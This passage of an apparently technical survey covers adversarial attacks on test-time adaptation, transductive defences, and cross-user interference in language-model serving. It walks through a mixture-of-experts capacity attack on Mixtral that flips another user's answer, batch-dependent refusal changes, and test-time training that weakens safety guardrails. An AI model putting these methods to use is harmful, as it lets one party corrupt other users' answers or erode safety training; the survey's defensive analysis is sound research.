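2. The attacker receives a test set with its true labels and alters every image within a fixed limit. The attacker knows the training data, the initial model and the defender's procedure, but not the random numbers that the defender will draw later.
3. The defender receives the altered images without labels and produces a new model.
4. A referee measures the new model's accuracy on the altered images.

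The defender retrains the model on the attacker's images, so changing the images also changes the model they have to fool. An attacker can repeatedly fool the current model and simulate the defender's retraining on the resulting images, but this often fails because images that fool one model may not fool the next, which has been trained on them.

The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) instead keeps every model from the simulation. In each round, the attacker looks for images that fool all of them, either by raising the average loss or by concentrating on the model that is hardest to fool. The attacker finally submits the set that did the most damage to the model retrained on it. The reasoning is that images that fool many related models will probably fool the real model, even though the attacker never sees it.

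The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks designed for fixed models.

| Defence | What it does at test time | Adversarially trained fixed model | Defence under AutoAttack | Defence under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | Retrains on the stored training examples most similar to each input | 44.30% | 77.90% | 39.60% |
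| DENT | Adjusts BN scales and shifts by entropy minimisation | 58.00% | 78.80% | 59.30% |
| DANN | Trains a new network whose features match across training and test images | 39.49% | 66.61% | 5.53% |
| Transductive adversarial training | Repeats adversarial training with fresh random numbers | 45.29% | 72.12% | 54.12% |

The first three defences seemed to add more than 20 points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared once the attacker took the retraining into account. RMC ended up worse than the fixed model. DENT is the most relevant to test-time adaptation because it is closely related to TENT. Across seven adversarially trained base models, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Images that fooled the fixed model with high confidence broke DENT about as well as GMSA did.

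Chen and colleagues also used photographs of traffic signs to test a version of Rejectron that uses no training labels. It rejected images from one common attack, as intended, but accepted many from another and made large errors on them. It also rejected every image with slightly increased brightness, although the classifier labelled those correctly. The theorem permits these unnecessary rejections, but they would make the filter of little use in bright sunlight.

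### The gain from fresh randomness

Transductive adversarial training was the exception. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was almost 9 points higher than the fixed model's on CIFAR-10, and on handwritten digits it rose from 86.61% to 94.27%. The attacker trained ten models with different random numbers and crafted images to fool them all, but the images transferred poorly to an eleventh model the defender trained afterwards.

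This gain may not come from transduction. Chen and colleagues write that the arrival of the test images triggers the retraining, but they do not say how the new model learns from them. The attacker also had full access to the fixed model and none to the retrained one, so the comparison partly measures the value of keeping a model secret. A defender might get the same benefit by training a model in advance and not revealing it, at least until attackers had queried it enough to imitate it.

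A defence in the earlier paper by Chen and colleagues does learn from the test images. It combines adversarial training with matching the features of training and test images, and it reached 53.53% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 41.06% for a fixed model. Retraining without feature matching achieved a similar 54.12%, so there is no evidence here that the matching itself helped, though the two experiments may differ in other ways.

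Retraining without the test images is also safe for other users, because no one's input enters the training. But it takes a lot of computation, since the operator has to train a network from scratch for every batch.

Palumbo and colleagues later combined transduction with abstention and reported a score of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 under GMSA and other attacks, when the best published figure for a fixed model was 66.6%. They counted rejecting an altered image as a success, and the fixed model could not reject anything, so the gap overstates how much labelling improved.

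### Adaptive defences that use one input at a time

Designers also often overestimated the robustness of defences that adapt to each input separately. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined nine defences that run an iterative procedure at test time, either to clean up the image or to adjust the model. All nine were less robust than reported, and four made a robust base model worse by 1 to 5.5 points. The defences took 2 to 518 times as long as plain prediction.

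One of the nine defences alters each image to make the model more confident in the class it already predicts. This can rarely change the predicted label, so it can rarely correct a mistake. The defence seemed to work because very confident predictions leave an attacker with gradients close to zero. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but an attack that uses only the predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the base model without the defence.

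Some of the errors came from the test software. When AutoAttack fails to fool a model, it returns the original image by default. Researchers who ran AutoAttack on the fixed base model and passed the results to the defence were therefore testing the defence largely on unaltered images.

Eight of the nine defences do not use other test inputs, so this study is evidence more about test-time computation than about transduction. Its results, like those of Chen and colleagues, concern image classifiers from 2020 to 2022 and do not measure how well later defences work. However, SAFER's collapse under an adaptive attack in 2026 showed that the problem the study identified persists.

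### Protecting the set and protecting one user

The results in favour of transduction do not contradict the attacks on TTA, because they concern a different attacker and count mistakes differently.

| | What the attacker may change | Labelled training data needed at test time? | What the result limits or measures | Is one chosen benign input safe from other users' inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejectron | Any test inputs, without limit | Yes | Share of wrong labels, and share of unaltered inputs rejected | Its label is, but the learner may reject it |
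| Montasser and colleagues' learner | Every test input, by up to r | Yes | Share of wrong labels | No |
| Ashtiani and colleagues' fixed rule | Each test input, by up to r | No, only during training | Expected error on a new altered input | Yes |
| DENT | Every test image, by up to 8/255 | No | Average accuracy on altered images | Not tested |
| TeBN and TENT | Other inputs in the batch | No | No guarantee | No |

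Rejectron comes closest to protecting an individual. It fixes h before the test inputs arrive, so another user's input cannot change a label from "truck" to "frog", though it can cause Rejectron to give no answer. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate their approach with intervals on a line when all the training examples are negative. The learner rejects any gap between neighbouring training examples that holds more than k test inputs. Suppose k is 5 and one benign input lies alone in a gap. The learner labels it, but if an attacker submits five more inputs in the same gap, the learner rejects all six. The theorem limits how many benign users this can happen to, but it does not determine which ones.

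The learner of Montasser and colleagues can mislabel the input of a victim chosen by an attacker. They accept this, and write of their guarantee that "we might still get a few examples wrong, but that's OK". A small example shows how an attacker could exploit such errors. Inputs are points on a line, those above 4.5 are truly positive, and natural inputs never fall between 2 and 7. The attacker can move inputs by up to r = 1. The training examples nearest the boundary are a negative at 0 and a positive at 12, and the victim submits an unaltered input at 7. When several thresholds qualify, the learner chooses the middle of the widest gap, as Vapnik would recommend.

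1. Without an attacker, the gaps are 0 to 7 and 7 to 12. The first is wider, so the threshold is 3.5 and the victim correctly gets "positive".
2. The attacker takes a natural input at 2, moves it to 3 and submits it.
3. The gaps are now 0 to 3, 3 to 7 and 7 to 12. The last is the widest, so the threshold moves to 9.5 and the victim gets "negative".

The threshold of 9.5 meets both of the learner's conditions, so the theorem covers it. If thousands of other test inputs lie below 0 or above 12, the learner labels them all correctly and the error rate is tiny. With a large training set, few natural inputs can fall in a gap with no training examples, so the average error stays low. But an attacker targeting a particular victim does not need many such inputs.

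### Transduction or the adaptation rule?

The example contains no normalisation, entropy loss or gradient step, so some of the risk comes from transduction itself. If an input's label can depend on other test inputs, an attacker who controls those inputs may be able to change the label. Only functional independence rules this out for every input.

How much an attacker can do depends on the rule the learner uses. In the example, the labelled training data limit the attacker to flipping the labels of inputs between 0 and 12, because every threshold the learner may choose labels an input at 13 as positive. Rejectron is stricter and uses the test set only to decide when to abstain. TeBN has no such limit, because it never checks the batch statistics against labelled examples. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-C, a few malicious images gave the attacker almost complete control over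 a chosen prediction. That much control comes from the adaptation rules in use, and median and blended normalisation reduce it while keeping the method transductive.

The safer transductive rules cannot readily replace TTA, however. They need the labelled training data at test time, which operators of TTA often lack. The learner of Montasser and colleagues also assumes that natural test inputs follow the training distribution, but people turn to TTA when that assumption is false. Rejectron drops the assumption but may refuse to answer when the distribution shifts. A shared service would need correct labels for each benign user under a real distribution shift, whatever the other users submit, and none of these rules guarantees that.

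## Shared batches and test-time learning in language models

Queries in a batch share hardware, and some ways of sharing it let one user's query change another user's answer, even if the language model learns from neither. Most language models keep their weights fixed while in use and normalise each input separately, which rules out the attacks on TTA that work through weight updates or shared normalisation statistics.

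### Competing for places in an expert network

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, some layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and a small router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores for it. Mixtral-8x7B, an open MoE model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so processing a token takes only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters.

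Some experts attract far more tokens than others. To avoid wasting memory and computing time, an operator can limit how many tokens each expert processes per batch. With n experts, k experts per token, and B queries of T tokens each, the limit is

capacity = C · kBT / n

rounded to a whole number. The average load on an expert is kBT/n, so C sets how far above the average a popular expert may go.

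*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows how this limit links the queries in a batch. The router it studies goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to its highest-scoring expert, then goes through the batch again for the next-highest. Suppose two users each submit two tokens, and all four tokens have the same highest-scoring expert, which has room for two. If the first user's tokens come earlier in the batch, they take both places, and the second user's tokens continue to the next layer without that expert's contribution. The second user's tokens would have received it if the first user's query had been different.

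This breaks functional independence, but it is not transductive learning, because the router does not use the other queries to improve an answer. Another user's tokens make no difference until an expert is full, and then the victim's token loses that expert's entire contribution. With shared normalisation statistics, by contrast, any change to one input slightly shifts the results for all the others.

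### An attack on one sum

Hayes and colleagues tested the attack on Mixtral with the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=". The batch held eight queries of 12 tokens each. The average load was 24 tokens per expert, and they set the limit for each expert at 38. The attacker wrote the seven queries other than the victim's, saw the model's scores for possible next tokens, and could ensure that the victim's query came last.

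The attacker did not need the model's weights and instead repeatedly replaced a few random tokens in the malicious queries, keeping the changes that brought the model closer to a wrong answer. At the start, one expert processed 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. By the 60th round, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, and the model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1".

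Hayes and colleagues call this a toy setting, and several of its features favour the attacker:

- Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they had to add one. The unmodified model was not vulnerable.
- The model was unsure to begin with. It gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%, so a small disturbance could reverse them.
- The attack failed when the limit was 48 tokens or more, and when the victim's query came first in the batch.
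- The attacker controlled seven of the eight queries, a much larger share than in the main tests of DIA.

The malicious queries also worked against a prompt they weren't made for. When Hayes and colleagues reused them against two other sums, the model got one wrong. Later work by the same researchers found that this kind of dependence can also leak private text from another user's query.

Removing the limit prevents the attack completely. Hayes and colleagues found that raising the limit, shuffling the batch or choosing experts partly at random also stopped their random search, but they do not regard these measures as guarantees. In a shuffled batch of eight, for example, the victim's query still comes last one time in eight.

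### Whether current models still route this way

Several open models avoid the problem by never dropping tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens during training or inference, because its developers balance the load on the experts by other means. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that existing MoE models often do the same during inference.

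They also propose bringing back capacity limits, because the hardware has to wait for the busiest expert. In one model, that expert received more than seven times the average load. Limiting capacity and letting tokens use spare experts on the same chip made a version of Mixtral 1.85 times as fast without reducing its average accuracy.

When an expert is full, He and colleagues recommend dropping the tokens with the lowest router scores rather than the last ones in the batch. With a limit of 1.5 times the average load, the average score on eight benchmarks was 63.1 under this rule and 55.1 when later tokens were dropped, compared with 64.0 without a limit. The rule removes the advantage of coming early in the batch, but an attacker's tokens can still displace a victim's if their router scores for the same expert are higher.

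Other methods deliberately make routing depend on the batch. *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, by Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), aims to reduce the time spent loading experts from memory. In Qwen3-30B, one token uses eight of 128 experts, but 16 tokens from different queries together use about 82. The method gives each token a few of its highest-scoring experts, then lets it use others only if they are already being loaded for another token in the batch. This cut the time spent in the MoE layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on a larger model, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

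How much a token gains from experts loaded for other queries depends on what those queries are. When Oncescu and colleagues gave each token only three experts, Qwen3-30B scored 51.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems. When tokens could also use experts loaded for other tokens in the batch, it scored 80.0%, close to the unmodified model's 80.4%. An attacker who filled the batch with queries that needed few experts, or unsuitable ones, might remove much of that gain. The benchmark batches contained ordinary questions, so they did not test this attack.

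Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) cite four methods of this general type in *SafeStart* and point out that these methods make a token's computation depend on other requests. The dependence that Hayes and colleagues warned about is therefore absent from some widely used open models but common in research on making such models faster. A company that keeps its model closed does not have to disclose its routing, so its customers cannot easily tell whether the model has this dependence.

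### Answers that change with the load

Even a model that routes each token independently can give different answers in different batches, because computers round and the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

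*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on how many queries it handles at once. With one query, it may split a long sum between several computing units to keep them all busy, but with many, it can give each unit a complete sum. According to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), nearly all language-model services give varying answers to the same prompt mainly because the number of queries in a batch rises and falls with demand.

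The differences start small but can grow, because each generated token affects all later ones. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load. The model's wording changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone who checked only the average would have missed the changes.

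Rounding rarely changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) estimates that batch conditions genuinely changed the behaviour of three small models in about 0.16% of cases. A separate experiment varied the other requests running at the same time and found no overall effect. But it could only detect effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, and it confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

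Rounding also gives an attacker little control. Other users' queries affect only the order in which the processor adds the victim's numbers. The attacker would need a victim whose two most likely next tokens were almost tied, and would have only a few possible orders to choose from.

Compressed number formats may give an attacker more influence over other users' results. To store values in eight bits, some systems first divide them by a common scale, and Xin and colleagues note that one way of setting this scale uses the whole batch. An unusually large value in one query could then change how the system rounds the values in other queries, much as an outlier shifts the statistics in batch normalisation. Calculating a separate scale for each token avoids this.

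### What batch-invariant inference costs

Zhao and colleagues call an operation batch-invariant if its output for a request does not depend on the other requests in the batch or on the request's position in it. This is functional independence down to the last bit. Developers usually achieve it by fixing the order of addition in every kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the processor. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, offer a mode that does this.

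These modes were slow at first. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a test in which adding one request that needed reproducible output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. It suggests that such slowdowns may be why operators used the technique mostly for debugging and verification. Work later in the year reduced the slowdown considerably.

| System | How it makes rounding independent of the batch | Reported cost |
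|---|---|---|
| Modes built into vLLM and SGLang | They use one fixed kernel for each operation | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, in Xin and colleagues' tests |
| CoRun (August 2026) | It processes each prompt alone, then generates text in padded batches of constant size | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, compared with 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels |
| Detent (November 2026) | It keeps several fast kernels but stops the batch from determining which one runs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |

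Detent's low overhead depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In the worst mismatch that Xin and colleagues tested, responses took 4.17 times as long as with the right settings. The technical report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a large open MoE model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the model's training and inference software and calls the overhead during text generation negligible.

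Kadadekar's results suggest that the technique also works for refusals. Of 55 cases whose scores had previously changed with the batch, 22 changed again under standard vLLM and none did under its batch-invariant mode.

Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, but expert capacity limits break that assumption. An expert at its limit can drop a token because of other tokens in the batch, even when every sum is exact. If an operator turned on a batch-invariant mode to fix rounding but also limited expert capacity, one user's query could still affect another's answer.

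Batch-invariant software makes such a dependence easier to find. An operator can run the same query alongside many different ones and compare its outputs, as Xin and colleagues did using the exact bits of the model's token probabilities. On ordinary software, harmless differences in rounding would change many of these outputs and could hide an attack. Batch-invariant software removes those differences, so any remaining change in the output must come from something else the queries share.

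### Whose data update whose weights

Some language models learn while in use, which researchers call test-time training or test-time learning. Whether this puts one user at risk from another depends on whose data change the weights and who gets answers from the changed model.

The narrowest design learns from the current query. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes a model that takes a few gradient steps on the query, or on a small set of related examples, before it answers. It then discards the changed weights, as MEMO does.

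A second design keeps what it learns for one user's session. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) give each session an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. If φₜ is the adapter after turn t and qₜ is the user's query, then

φₜ = U(φₜ₋₁, qₜ)

where U is the update rule. The model answers each query with the adapter from the turn before. Every session starts with an empty adapter, and the service deletes it at the end, so a user's queries can affect that user's later answers but nobody else's. This is the same kind of isolation as keeping separate normalisation weights for each user.

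The widest of the three designs updates the model on a pool of questions. In test-time reinforcement learning, for example, a model answers a set of unlabelled questions repeatedly and learns to prefer its most frequent answer to each. If several users supply the questions and all get answers from the updated model, one user's questions can change another's answers. This is the risk found in batch-wise TTA, and the other two designs do not create it.

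| Data used for an update | How long the change lasts | Whose answers it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The current query | One answer | The same user's |
| One user's session | Until the session ends | The same user's |
| Queries from many users | Until the operator resets or replaces the weights | Every user's |

The two narrower designs carry a different risk because users can alter the model that answers them, including its safety training. Feng and colleagues tested four open models and found that updates kept within a session raised unsafe compliance by an average of 13 percentage points compared with the same sessions without updates.

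A session can also contain text that its user did not write. If a user pastes in a stranger's document and an adapter learns from it, the stranger can influence the adapter and therefore later answers in that session. The same text could mislead a model with fixed weights, but only while the text remained in the conversation.

### Which design is in use

There is little public evidence about which of these designs, if any, commercial services use. Feng and colleagues assume a provider that keeps updates within a session, and they built their own test system from open models. Antonelli and colleagues also assume a provider that offers test-time training. The *DeepSeek-V4* report mentions online learning only as a future possibility. Even so, a service could be learning from its users as it runs without the provider having announced it.

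A company can also pool data more slowly, by collecting conversations and training its next model on them. Like the email provider that retrains its spam filter once a week, the company has time to filter the data and test the new model before release. This retraining would become the equivalent of batch-wise TTA for language models if the cycle were so short that the model learned from one user's query and answered another's before anyone could check the update.
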